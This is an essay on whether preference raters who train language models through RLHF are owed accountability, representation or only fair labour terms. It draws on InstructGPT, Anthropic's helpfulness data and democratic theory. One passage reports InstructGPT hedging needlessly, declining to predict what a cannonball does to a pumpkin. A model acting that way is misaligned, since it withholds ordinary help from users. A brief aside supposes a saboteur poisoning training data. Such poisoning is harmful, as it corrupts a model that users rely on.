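# What AI developers would owe preference raters if raters are constituents of the system

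## What preference raters do, and what it would mean to call them constituents

Preference raters are people whom AI companies pay, directly or through a contractor, to judge which of a language model's answers is better. Researchers also call them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. The companies use the raters' judgments to train the model. The best-known method for doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

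Raters are formally contractors, but their task is to judge how a machine that other people will use should behave. This raises the question of whether they are also constituents of the system, meaning people whose views or interests the system or its developer must answer to. Four possible obligations seem to depend on the answer. A developer might have to recruit raters who represent some wider population, obtain their informed consent to the role, compensate them for more than their hours, and answer for the values they put into the model.

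### From a comparison to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of writing, which makes it fluent but not useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and the model produced three more requests for stories. Nobody has a formula for a good story that a computer could train against, but most people can tell which of two stories is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that ability.

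The developer writes instructions on what raters should look for, such as helpfulness, truthfulness or the absence of harm. Raters then read a prompt (a user's request) and several answers from the model, and rank the answers. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The contractors first wrote sample answers, which the researchers used to train GPT-3 directly. They also ranked between four and nine machine-written answers at a time, for some 33,000 prompts in total. Each ranking of nine answers gave 36 pairwise comparisons.

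Raters disagree, so the developer has to decide how to combine their judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists aggregation as a separate step, in which a developer might take a majority vote or record the percentage on each side. OpenAI mostly skipped this step for its InstructGPT models. Contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, but to save money the researchers had a single contractor label most comparisons. OpenAI then combined the contractors' judgments at the next stage by training one reward model on all of them.

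A reward model predicts how raters would score an answer. It gives each answer a number, r, and the usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70% of raters prefer A, the best fit sets σ(r(A) − r(B)) to 0.7, so the gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, the logarithm of the odds. Only the gap has meaning, because adding ten to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. We can't tell from the gap who disagreed. It is 0.85 whether the same three raters in ten dissent on every question of this kind or all ten waver, each choosing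 A 70% of the time.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, without human labels. From the score they also subtracted a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the model they had trained on the sample answers.

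The developer picks β, and that choice can strongly affect how closely the model's answers match the raters' preferences. If the starting model was equally likely to give answer A or answer B, training reached its theoretical optimum, and nothing else entered the calculation, a reward gap of 0.85 would yield odds of (7/3)^(1/β) in favour of A. With β = 1, the model would give A 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With β = 0.1, the odds would be nearly 4,800 to 1, and the model would almost never give the answer that three in ten raters preferred.

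Some other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Coyne thinks almost every question about the role of raters in RLHF also applies to these methods.

Raters as a group had a large effect on GPT-3. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Any one rater probably had a much smaller effect. When the researchers split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, the models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Most of what one group could contribute was therefore already present in the other four groups' choices.

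### Who does the rating in 2026

Some raters in 2026 are crowdworkers who pick up tasks on a platform, some are staff of outsourcing firms, and some are specialists sought for their expertise. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic writes that it engages crowd workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes coders, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists who find specialist work through firms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, at rates that reach $150 an hour or more, but with little security. This mixture complicates the moral question, because correcting a contract looks like an expert service, while choosing the less offensive of two jokes looks more like a vote.

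Models now do part of what raters did in 2022. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model ranks the answers instead of a person, and Coyne reports that in early studies this worked about as well as human feedback or better, at a much lower price. Developers write the standard that the model ranks by, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, Claude uses the document to construct training data, including "rankings of possible responses", which is what raters produce. In a 2026 post on its alignment research blog, Anthropic says it aligns Claude through synthetic documents that accord with the constitution, demonstrations of constitutional answers to difficult questions, and a diverse set of reinforcement learning environments. It does not list human comparisons separately.

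OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as a target for training and evaluation. Dozens of people have contributed text, anyone at the company may propose changes, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version, with public feedback as one input. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a separate exercise in which it collected views on the Spec from over 1,000 people worldwide, turned them into guidelines, and reviewed those internally before updating the text.

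So AI has partly replaced human raters, but outsiders have little information with which to measure how far. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material, and elsewhere lists user feedback and synthetic data from AI models. It includes no information on who the raters were or what share of the preferences came from people.

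The point at which values enter a model does seem to have moved. In 2022 a contractor with a set of instructions settled many hard cases by choosing an answer. By 2026 developers settle more of them beforehand in a written constitution or specification, which models then apply. The case for calling raters constituents because they are the main source of a model's values is therefore weaker than it was in 2022. The change does not weaken claims that rest on the work itself, such as the claim to decent pay.

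### Whose preferences the model ends up with

Ouyang and colleagues raised the matter themselves, under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" Their discussion covers a past training run with some 40 contractors, but it is unusually plain about where a model's preferences come from. Some came from the labelers, who gave their judgments as paid work and under instructions. Some came from the researchers, who wrote those instructions and ruled on edge cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the preferences, because their prompts determined what the training covered, and OpenAI had admitted most of those customers from a waitlist that started with its own employees.

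InstructGPT's excessive hedging shows how these sources mix. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to make a prediction. They suspected that the hedging came partly from their own instruction to contractors to reward epistemic humility. If they were right, the contractors passed on the researchers' preference, and training exaggerated it.

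The paper does not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. It adds the end users of products built on the model, and the wider population the model may affect, to the list of people to consider, and it holds that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, are firmer about who has to deal with the problem. They argue that the organisation that builds an application with RLHF must specify the ethics it used and answer questions about whose preferences it included and how it weighed them. This duty to answer questions about raters is different from a duty to be accountable to them.

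### Influence, constituency and representation

People easily confuse three claims about raters. The first is that raters influence the model. This causal claim is true, because if they had judged differently, the reward model would have learned different scores and the finished model would have behaved differently. The second is that raters are constituents. This is a moral claim that the developer must answer to them, which at the least means considering their views or interests and having reasons to offer when it overrides them. The third is that raters are representatives, meaning that they speak or act for other people, such as users or the public.

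Influencing a model does not by itself make someone its constituent. Anthropic's summary of the training content for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and anyone whose page was used in training had some influence on the model. A saboteur who slipped poisoned examples into the data would also have influenced it, perhaps greatly. If influence were enough, Anthropic would have to answer to both of them, and perhaps more to the saboteur.

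A defender of raters can reply that their influence is special because the developer asked them which answer was better and trained the model on their judgments. This is a fair reply, but it bases the duty on the developer's request rather than on the raters' influence. The defender then has to explain why asking and paying for a judgment makes the developer accountable to the person who gave it. A government that hires people to translate a statute also asks for their judgment, and their choice of words may change how courts apply the law, but the legislature is not accountable to them.

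People can also be constituents without having influenced the system. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users. It distinguishes them from people whose interests Claude should give weight to, such as a third party in a conversation. The third party's interests count even if that person never contributed to the training data. Raters do not become principals by rating, however many comparisons they supply. The distinction concerns how Claude should treat the people it deals with, so it does not settle what Anthropic owes its raters. But in drawing it, Anthropic decided whose instructions and interests count on grounds unrelated to who shaped the model.

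A representative needs some link to the people they speak for, such as being chosen by them or drawn from among them by a fair procedure, and influence alone doesn't provide one. Coyne thinks a random or representative group of raters could, under some conditions, have authority over how a model behaves, but he finds it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority just by being an annotator. Philosophers have grounded one person's authority over another in consent, fairness, the good results it brings and democratic representation, and a rating job by itself supplies none of these.

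The developer owes something to raters themselves if they are constituents, but chiefly to the people they represent if they are representatives. Raters who are representatives also take on duties of their own. A rater who speaks for the nurses of Manila, for example, cannot simply choose the answer she likes. The same person might be both a constituent and a representative, like a member of parliament who votes in her own district, or she might be neither.

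To test how much a proposed obligation depends on raters being constituents, we can suppose that they are only workers and ask whether the developer would still have that obligation. It would still owe them prompt payment, as any client owes any contractor. It would not owe them a vote on whether to release the model, just as bricklayers are not owed a say in who moves into the house. Other obligations may remain in a weaker form, in which case only the part that is lost depends on raters being constituents.

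People can defend an obligation that survives the test without settling whether raters are constituents, but its survival is not evidence that raters are only workers. A duty that concerns raters may also be owed to someone else instead. For example, users might have a claim to a broader pool of raters even if no rater has a claim to be in it.

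## The case that raters are contracted labour

Raters applied for a job, did it and were paid. People who see them as contracted labour think this settles most of what the developer owes them. The developer wanted judgments and the raters sold them, even when the judgments were about right and wrong. This view has serious arguments behind it, though it can sound like a refusal to consider the question when stated so briefly. Some of those arguments hold even if others fail.

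### Raters as an extension of the developer

Coyne's extension model starts from the idea that developers might not need raters at all if their own staff had time to compare every pair of answers. Developers have views about what makes an answer good but too little time to apply them to tens of thousands of cases, so they hire other people to do it. On this model, a rater should answer as she thinks the developer would, even where she disagrees. If the developer thinks one of her choices is wrong, Coyne sees "no reason at all not to overrule" her.

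Coyne's point is about what developers have reason to do. On the labour view, overruling a rater also does her no wrong. A newspaper editor who restores a comma the copy-editor removed hasn't denied the copy-editor a vote, because the copy-editor's job was to produce the text the editor wanted. Similarly, a developer that overrules a rater is correcting a mistaken guess about what the developer wants, and nobody has a right to have their mistaken guesses carried out.

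A developer that wants raters to reproduce its own judgment should hire people who are likely to do so, drop those who diverge too far, and treat disagreement as noise. Coyne argues that, on the extension model, complaints that a rater pool is unrepresentative are misplaced. We should even expect the pool to resemble the developer's staff.

When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues labelled prompts and answers for sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked sets of answers. They then compared each candidate's labels and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their labels and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but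 made the final choice subjectively.

The instructions also fit the view that raters are contracted labour. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who worked on both could have had to rank the same two answers in opposite orders. This is routine for someone carrying out a client's brief, but it would be a strange request if the company wanted to learn the contractor's own values.

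Other parts of the process fit the contracted-labour view less well. OpenAI also asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech, because it wanted a team that together covered a broad range. Coyne takes this as a sign of the evidence model, since the company was looking for knowledge its researchers might lack. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, OpenAI instructed contractors to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

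It is also unclear how far the developer's researchers shared a single judgment that raters could copy. In earlier work on summaries that Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The tasks were different, so we can't compare this figure directly with the 75% cutoff. But it suggests that on many hard cases the researchers had no common view, and the contractor had to supply one. Raters who did this could still be contracted labour, just as an electrician is still doing contracted work when she decides where to put a socket that the architect forgot.

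Raters may see their role this way without being told to. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) draws on earlier studies of annotation work to argue that annotators tend to put what they think the client expects ahead of their own views. This supports the extension model as a description of what raters do, but it is poor support for what they should do, because the paper traces the habit to clients' power over annotators. Deferring to whoever controls their next task doesn't mean annotators agree that their own views should not count.

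### Work that a researcher could do

In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) conclude that crowdworkers who label training data are usually better understood as additional labour for the research team than as human subjects under the Common Rule, the US federal regulation that protects people whom researchers study. Researchers sometimes do this labelling themselves. The paper gives the example of studies that need someone to highlight the passages in a text that justify its label. One team hired crowdworkers to do this, and another did it themselves.

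The argument has two steps, and the first is an appeal to symmetry. If either of two people could do a piece of work, how we classify it should depend on what the work involves, not on who does it. So if a researcher labels one batch and a crowdworker labels the next, we should classify both in the same way. This step alone doesn't show that they are contracted labour, because we could consistently call both of them human subjects.

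Researchers who label their own data are not experimenting on themselves. They supply the labels, but the labels are not about them, and the team uses the labels to build tools such as a training set rather than to learn about the labellers. If supplying information to a research project were enough to make someone a human subject, every member of every research team would be one, which Kaushik and colleagues consider absurd.

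A defender of the labour view can borrow an argument that wasn't originally about constituents. A researcher who spends an afternoon ranking a model's answers doesn't seem to gain a right to have the model or the company answer to her, so it is hard to see how a contractor could gain one by ranking the next batch. At OpenAI, the researchers and contractors even used the same labelling interface.

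Symmetry can also be a problem for the labour view. If the work is the same, a contractor might ask why the researcher gets a salary, authorship of the paper and a part in writing the instructions. Kaushik and colleagues answer this in a footnote comparing employees with independent contractors. Prior agreements can change what people are entitled to without changing the kind of activity they do. That seems right, but it means we can't determine what raters are due from symmetry alone, because much depends on the agreement.

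The argument also depends on the researcher being a real substitute for the rater, which is doubtful in one well-known project. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic had crowdworkers hold conversations with its models and choose between two responses at each turn. Some picked the more helpful and honest response, while others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic did not set out to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let the crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit".

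The developer screened crowdworkers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. It did not screen them for agreement with its staff. When researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples, the two agreed around 63% of the time, where chance would have given 50%. The researchers would therefore have chosen the other response in more than a third of these cases.

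We can't tell how much of that gap came from differing values. Bai and colleagues suspected that the examples were an unrepresentative sample, and some of the disagreement was probably carelessness. For instance, the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. But if a developer wants to know what a particular person finds harmful, a researcher with different values can't do the job for her, because the same procedure will produce different data.

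The distinction between information from raters and information about them weakens at the same point. A choice that records how someone understands harm is partly information about that person. But it differs from the cases that Kaushik and colleagues treat as clear research on human subjects. In one, crowdworkers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analysed how deception varied with gender and age. Anthropic used its crowdworkers' choices mainly to train a model, not to draw conclusions about the crowdworkers.

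A defender of the labour view can give up symmetry here and rely instead on the evidence model, under which Coyne classifies the Anthropic project. Evidence gives a developer reason to change its mind. A developer that ignores good evidence is irrational, but it doesn't wrong the person who supplied that evidence. A mining company that pays a geologist for a survey and then drills somewhere else may be foolish, but the geologist has been paid and has no grievance.

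Anthropic's explanation fits this reading. It wanted to test its training techniques, and it hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give as good a return as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. These are reasons to collect many people's judgments, but they don't give those people authority over the model. When Anthropic reviewed its most prolific contributors, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. Buying most of the data from a few prolific workers is efficient, but output would be a poor basis for choosing political representatives.

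So symmetry fails where the developer wants the rater's own values, but its failure doesn't make her a constituent.

### Replaceable raters

The InstructGPT results also support the labour view. Reward models could predict a group of contractors' choices fairly well without being trained on that group's judgments. OpenAI also hired other raters from the same vendors, without a screening test, and used none of their work for training. These raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the raters whose judgments were used to train it. If someone else would have supplied much the same judgments, it is hard for any one rater to claim that the model is partly hers.

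The argument that raters are replaceable works against a rater who bases her claim on her personal influence, but much less well against other kinds of claim. A single voter almost never changes the result of a national election, and millions of others would have voted as she did, yet the government must still answer to her because her standing doesn't depend on being irreplaceable. The results also concern substitutes from the same vendors, who may well have resembled the original raters, so they don't show whether OpenAI could have replaced the whole pool with people from somewhere quite different and ended up with the same model.

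### The developer's property and its voice

Coyne defends treating the developer's judgment as the standard partly on grounds of ownership. A company has a reputational interest, and perhaps a free speech interest, in how its model talks to users. Coyne thinks this supports the extension model fairly strongly on matters of style and helpfulness, and a little elsewhere. For example, raters may know things about customers' tastes that would help the developer decide whether a model should sound excited or neutral, but the developer isn't morally required to consult them, because it is entitled to decide the tone of its own product.

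The argument doesn't cover every question a developer might want it to. Coyne thinks developers should seek binding input from the wider community on politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. To judge whether a phrase is offensive, he thinks they should find out the community's standards. He also warns that the extension model risks elitism and paternalism because it leaves decisions to an arbitrary few.

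Property often has limits of this sort. A homeowner may not burn tyres in her garden, for example. If she does, her neighbours have a complaint, but the gardener she hired doesn't gain one by having stacked the tyres. Similarly, the limits on a developer's property rights give a say to the people the model affects, but not to raters merely for having rated. The view that raters are contracted labour may therefore hold even where the property argument no longer applies.

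### What a contract settles

The remaining argument is that a free agreement settles what each side owes. A rater who sells her judgment at an agreed price, knowing roughly what it is for, has received what she bargained for. Giving her a further claim on the developer would change the terms afterwards. It might also be condescending, since she may have wanted only a job. Of OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors, 19 answered an anonymous survey. Overall, they enjoyed the work and thought the pay fair, though some found the work repetitive. This supports the argument only mildly, because the survey was voluntary and came from the client.

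Labour law limits what workers can agree to give up. In many countries, an employer may not pay an employee less than the minimum wage, even if she willingly agreed to less, and may not pay to be exempt from safety rules. Legislators made these protections impossible to sign away because people who need work will accept terms they shouldn't have to. Many raters are independent contractors and fall outside some of these laws, but that doesn't reduce their need for work.

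A rater's contract may also be with a vendor rather than the developer. Some of OpenAI's contractors came through Scale AI. If contracts alone determined a developer's obligations, it would owe nothing to raters whose only agreement was with a vendor, not even a warning before a disturbing task, a conclusion few defenders of the labour view would accept.

But raters have these claims because they are workers. A dishwasher has them too, without having shaped anyone's values. Even where workers have a say in a company, it needn't depend on what they contributed to the product. German law gives employees of large companies seats on the supervisory board, and cleaners on the payroll vote to fill them alongside engineers. So the contract argument doesn't fully account for what developers owe raters, but the claims it leaves out don't make raters constituents of the model.

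### Himmelreich against "democratizing AI"

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) criticises the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. This is a broader form of the view that raters are more than workers because rating is a form of democratic control over AI. Himmelreich argues that the call for participation rests on weak grounds, since it answers no real demand for legitimacy, and that it duplicates existing forms of governance. In his view, participation also takes resources, which leads to injustices, and is morally short-sighted in ways that create new problems. He thinks it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that make people call for it, and would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions.

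The point about legitimacy matters most for raters. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) set out the argument in *Beyond Participatory AI*. Participation is slow and expensive and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It could be justified if AI had coercive power, had a pervasive impact on people's lives, or involved them in a cooperative system. Himmelreich denies that AI meets any of these conditions. He argues that a court that adopts an algorithm was already coercive, and that the pervasive effects come from underlying social structures. He also denies that AI creates cooperative systems or draws people further into them. If he is right, a chatbot needs no legislature, so there is no such body for raters to belong to.

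Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is burdensome and don't want everyone to take part in everything, but they want representative groups to have real power over decisions. They also reject two of Himmelreich's claims. They argue that AI does coerce people, because medicine, finance and the courts now rely on it so heavily that people can't opt out. They also argue that its effects can't be attributed to society alone, because designers build values into a system, for instance when they decide what counts as fair, and the system then reinforces those values.

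Their point about coercion doesn't prove enough. Electricity is just as hard to opt out of, and many countries control it through legislatures and regulators, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends. Their point about impact is better. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, strengthen it with the example of social networks and search engines, which could not exist or affect so many lives without their algorithms. In such cases, no earlier institution had the same impact. The question is still disputed, and Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, regard eight common arguments against democratization as misconceptions, while allowing that it may have real drawbacks.

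Raters gain little if Himmelreich is wrong. Both replies give a say to people whom AI systems affect, and Wielinga and Buijsman particularly want to include oppressed groups. Some of these people may be raters, but others may never have compared two answers. To turn rating into democratic control, a developer would have to choose raters as representatives and give their decisions some force. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did this in the projects described here.

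Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying people who take part in governing AI, so that poorer people can afford to, and they hold that paid participation is no more exploitative than other paid labour. Members of parliament also draw salaries. Payment therefore can't show that raters are *only* workers, so the case that they are contracted labour has to rest on what the developer hired them to do.

### What the developer would still owe

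Even if raters are only workers, the developer has duties to them. Kaushik and colleagues point out that people who are not research subjects can still face risks to their well-being and autonomy, and that employers often hold sensitive information such as social security numbers and background checks. The researchers want to protect people whom research ethics leaves out through rules on employment, workplace safety and other labour practices, rather than by widening the definition of human subjects to include every crowdworker.

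Anthropic's 2022 project shows what some of these duties involve in practice. The crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful responses could come across upsetting material, so Anthropic warned them about it and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. When crowdworkers reported that some models responded more slowly, making each task take longer, Anthropic raised their pay to match. The reasons it should have done both are clear without treating raters as constituents of the system.

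Fair treatment also includes telling raters what the job is. Coyne criticises OpenAI's instruction to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because a rater could not tell whether to apply company policy, her own understanding of the words or the community's. A developer that wants raters to copy its judgment, and drops those who don't, should tell them so. A rater who is asked to use her own judgment and then loses work for doing so has the same complaint as any worker whose boss hides the standard she has to meet.

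The developer should be equally plain with everyone else. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* repeats a warning from earlier researchers about "participation-washing", in which cheap or unpaid annotation work is presented as inclusion but gives communities no real influence. A company that defends its treatment of raters by saying they are contracted labour can't also tell the public that their work gives a community a say in how the model behaves.

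## The case that raters are constituents

Anyone who argues that raters are constituents has to name a fact about them that makes the developer answerable to them, beyond the duties it has toward anyone who works for it. Political philosophers have proposed several such facts, mostly with citizens in mind. Four might apply to raters: they influence the model, they contribute labour to it, it affects them, or they represent the public. But any fact that makes raters constituents also does so for everyone else it applies to. If it applies to most of humanity, rating gives raters no special claim on the developer.

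### Influence and labour

Influence over the model is the weakest ground for treating raters as constituents, though it is the most obvious. It would also cover people who wrote web pages in the training data, and it would give the greatest standing to the developer's own staff, who write the instructions and design the training. A developer doesn't become accountable by answering to itself. Democratic theorists also tend to treat influence as a result of having standing, not a basis for it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, describe a family of views on which everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. On these views, someone who already influences the model has less to complain about than a user who can't.

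Influence may even weaken raters' case. We usually expect people with power over others to be accountable for how they use it, and a rater has a little power over every user who later reads the model's answers. That might be a reason for her to be accountable to users, but not for the developer to be accountable to her.

Labour looks more promising, because people have long based claims on it. John Locke argued in 1689 that a person who mixes his labour with something nobody owns makes it his property. But Locke also counted the turf his servant had cut as his own, so on his account what hired workers produce belongs to their employer. Even if raters did own a small part of the model, the natural remedy would be a share of the money rather than a say in how the model behaves.

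The political scientist Robert Dahl made a different argument from labour in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985). He argued that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it is also justified in governing companies, because employees, like citizens, have to live under decisions that other people make. Raters do too, since a developer or vendor sets their instructions and can stop sending them work. But the argument applies equally to people in accounts or catering, so it does not depend on the kind of work raters do.

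A defender who wants a claim specific to raters can point out that raters' judgments become part of the product. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier research that describes the people whose data trains AI systems as "co-designers". These people typically get no recognition, pay or real influence over the design, and Bachmann and colleagues agree that this is a fault. But their examples include people who solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots), share their location or post reviews online. The people who wrote the pretraining text would also count as co-designers. They supplied far more words than raters did, and without that text the model could not have written anything for a rater to judge.

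The defender can reply that raters meant to shape the model's behaviour, while a novelist whose book ended up in the training data did not. Requiring that intention narrows the constituents to raters, the developer's researchers, the people who draft its written principles and members of the public who comment on the drafts.

It is still unclear why people who contribute on purpose should be owed accountability instead of credit or pay. In the nineteenth century, the editors of what became the *Oxford English Dictionary* asked volunteers to read books and send in quotations showing how writers had used particular words. The dictionary was based on those quotations, and its prefaces thanked many of the volunteers. But the editors settled the definitions themselves, and it is hard to see how this wronged any of the volunteers.

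### The all-affected principle

Another approach bases inclusion on how a decision affects people, regardless of what they contribute to it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that I should want a say in decisions that significantly affect my life. The idea is at least as old as Justinian's code of Roman law, from which Fung and Gray quote the maxim that whatever touches everyone alike needs everyone's approval. Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970 and thought it probably the best general rule of inclusion available, but he immediately noticed how far it might reach. He recalled a friend in Latin America who had suggested, only half jokingly, that his people should vote in US elections.

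The political philosopher Robert Goodin accepted that conclusion. In a 2007 article, "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives", he argued that the narrow reading of the principle, which includes only the people a decision actually affects, is incoherent. We can't know whom a decision affects until it is made, and the outcome depends partly on who takes part. The same problem arises with the agenda, since people who weren't consulted might have put other options on it.

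In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) restates his view that a say should go to everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. That is nearly everyone alive, so the ideal would be a single worldwide electorate voting on everything. He would have guardians speak for people who can't speak for themselves, such as small children and future generations. He isn't worried about including too many people because, if people vote purely on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and make no difference to the result.

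The principle, when applied to a language model, includes both users and people who have never opened the program. For instance, a company may use the model to sort job applications, or a stranger may get an answer from the model falsely stating that a particular teacher has a criminal record. Bachmann and colleagues likewise define the stakeholders in an AI system as everyone it affects, often including the public at large, and add that stakeholders are typically not annotators.

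Raters are constituents on this view, but so are their neighbours. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the principle, concludes that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries around groups of decision-makers. A defender of raters needs such a boundary, with raters inside it.

A defender might do better with a version that gives people a say in proportion to their stake. Fung and Gray think this is the more natural reading, though harder to put into practice, and note that some institutions already come close to it. A school's parent–teacher association, for example, is normally open to that school's parents and teachers rather than the whole town. Dahl and Goodin wrote about governments, but many contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend the principle to companies. Influence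 can also take forms much weaker than a vote, such as a rule requiring decision-makers to review how their choices affect people.

On the proportional version, the strength of raters' claims depends on how much they have at stake in a decision. They have more at stake than anyone else in whether a batch of tasks contains graphic violence, how long they get for each comparison, and whether they lose work for disagreeing with the developer's staff. But teenagers and their parents have much more at stake in how the model should answer a teenager who asks about dieting than a rater who compared two draft answers.

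This is a real form of constituency, but it covers only decisions about rating and gives raters no special say over the model's values. A trade union would demand roughly the same thing, and someone who thinks raters are contracted labour could grant all of it.

### Standing for the public

Raters might instead have a say because they represent other people. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of the word. A representative may be someone whom others have authorised to act for them, someone they can hold to account afterwards, someone who resembles them (descriptive representation), or someone who acts in their interests.

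Raters have neither of the formal links, because users did not authorise them and cannot remove them. A developer could choose raters who resemble the public, and could ask them to act in the public's interests. Pitkin doubted that resemblance is enough for representation, because people can be held to account for what they do but not for what they are like.

Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, described looser kinds of representation in her 2003 article "Rethinking Representation". Some politicians speak for people outside their districts, who cannot vote for them. Others follow their own judgment, and voters choose them because they trust it. A rater whom the developer tells to judge as she sees fit is a little like the second kind of politician, though no voters chose her.

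A lottery might fill that gap. In *Against Elections*, Guerrero (2014) argues that choosing political officials by lottery would be better than electing them. His 2024 book on the same idea, which Greene (2026) reviews in *Lottocracy*, proposes 20 legislatures, each made up of 450 randomly chosen citizens and responsible for one policy area, such as health care or trade. Part of the appeal is that everyone has the same chance of selection, whereas elections favour people with charisma or money.

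A critical essay, Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, points out that about 99.997% of citizens would have no direct influence on policy at any given time, because they would no longer elect anyone. This is a serious objection to abolishing elections, but it matters much less for a language model, because users don't elect the people who decide how a chatbot behaves and so would lose no vote to a panel chosen by lot. The essay's other objection applies better to such a panel. Carers and small business owners would find it harder to accept a place than people who live off a trust fund, so people with the same chance of being selected wouldn't all have the same chance of serving.

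If raters are constituents because they stand for the public, then people who have never rated anything can be constituents too, since comparing answers is only one way to stand for the public. A citizens' assembly can also do it, and Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could when decisions are too technical for most people.

### Coyne's mini-legislature

Coyne's authority model applies the argument for lotteries to rating. A developer that trusts raters as evidence treats their judgments like a geologist's report, which matters because of its content. On the authority model, Coyne writes, people can give reasons "just in virtue of *who* they are". Their judgments give the developer a reason to act without first giving it a reason to believe anything. Suppose two friends can't agree on a restaurant and ask a third to choose. They now have a reason to go where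 she picks, even if they still think the food is better elsewhere.

Raters with this kind of authority would act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". The developer would consult them on high-impact decisions, and their decisions would always give the developer a reason to train the model accordingly. Coyne thinks their discretion can have limits. If the developer asks which answers are harmful, for instance, the raters' verdict has to be a reasonable view of harm.

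Coyne argues that many cases are so hard, and many questions so open, that answering them is closer to making a decision than to reporting a fact. This is a reply to the objection that raters almost always judge answers against some standard, such as helpfulness, and so seem to be giving evidence about what is helpful. Raters most clearly make a decision when the developer simply asks which answer they prefer. The wording of the question also matters. A rater asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" gives evidence about other people, while a rater asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" makes a decision.

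Raters have this authority over a developer only if the developer chooses them at random, or so that they represent the general population, and consents to the authority. Coyne admits that this consent is seldom explicit, but he thinks we can sometimes infer it from how the developer sets up the role and words the instructions.

A single rater meets neither condition. She got the job by applying for it, not by lot, and the developer agreed only to buy her judgments. Picking her by lot would be fairer, but she would still be a poor guide to what the public wants. If 60% of the public would choose answer A, one person drawn at random chooses B 40% of the time. A majority of five randomly drawn people chooses B about 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

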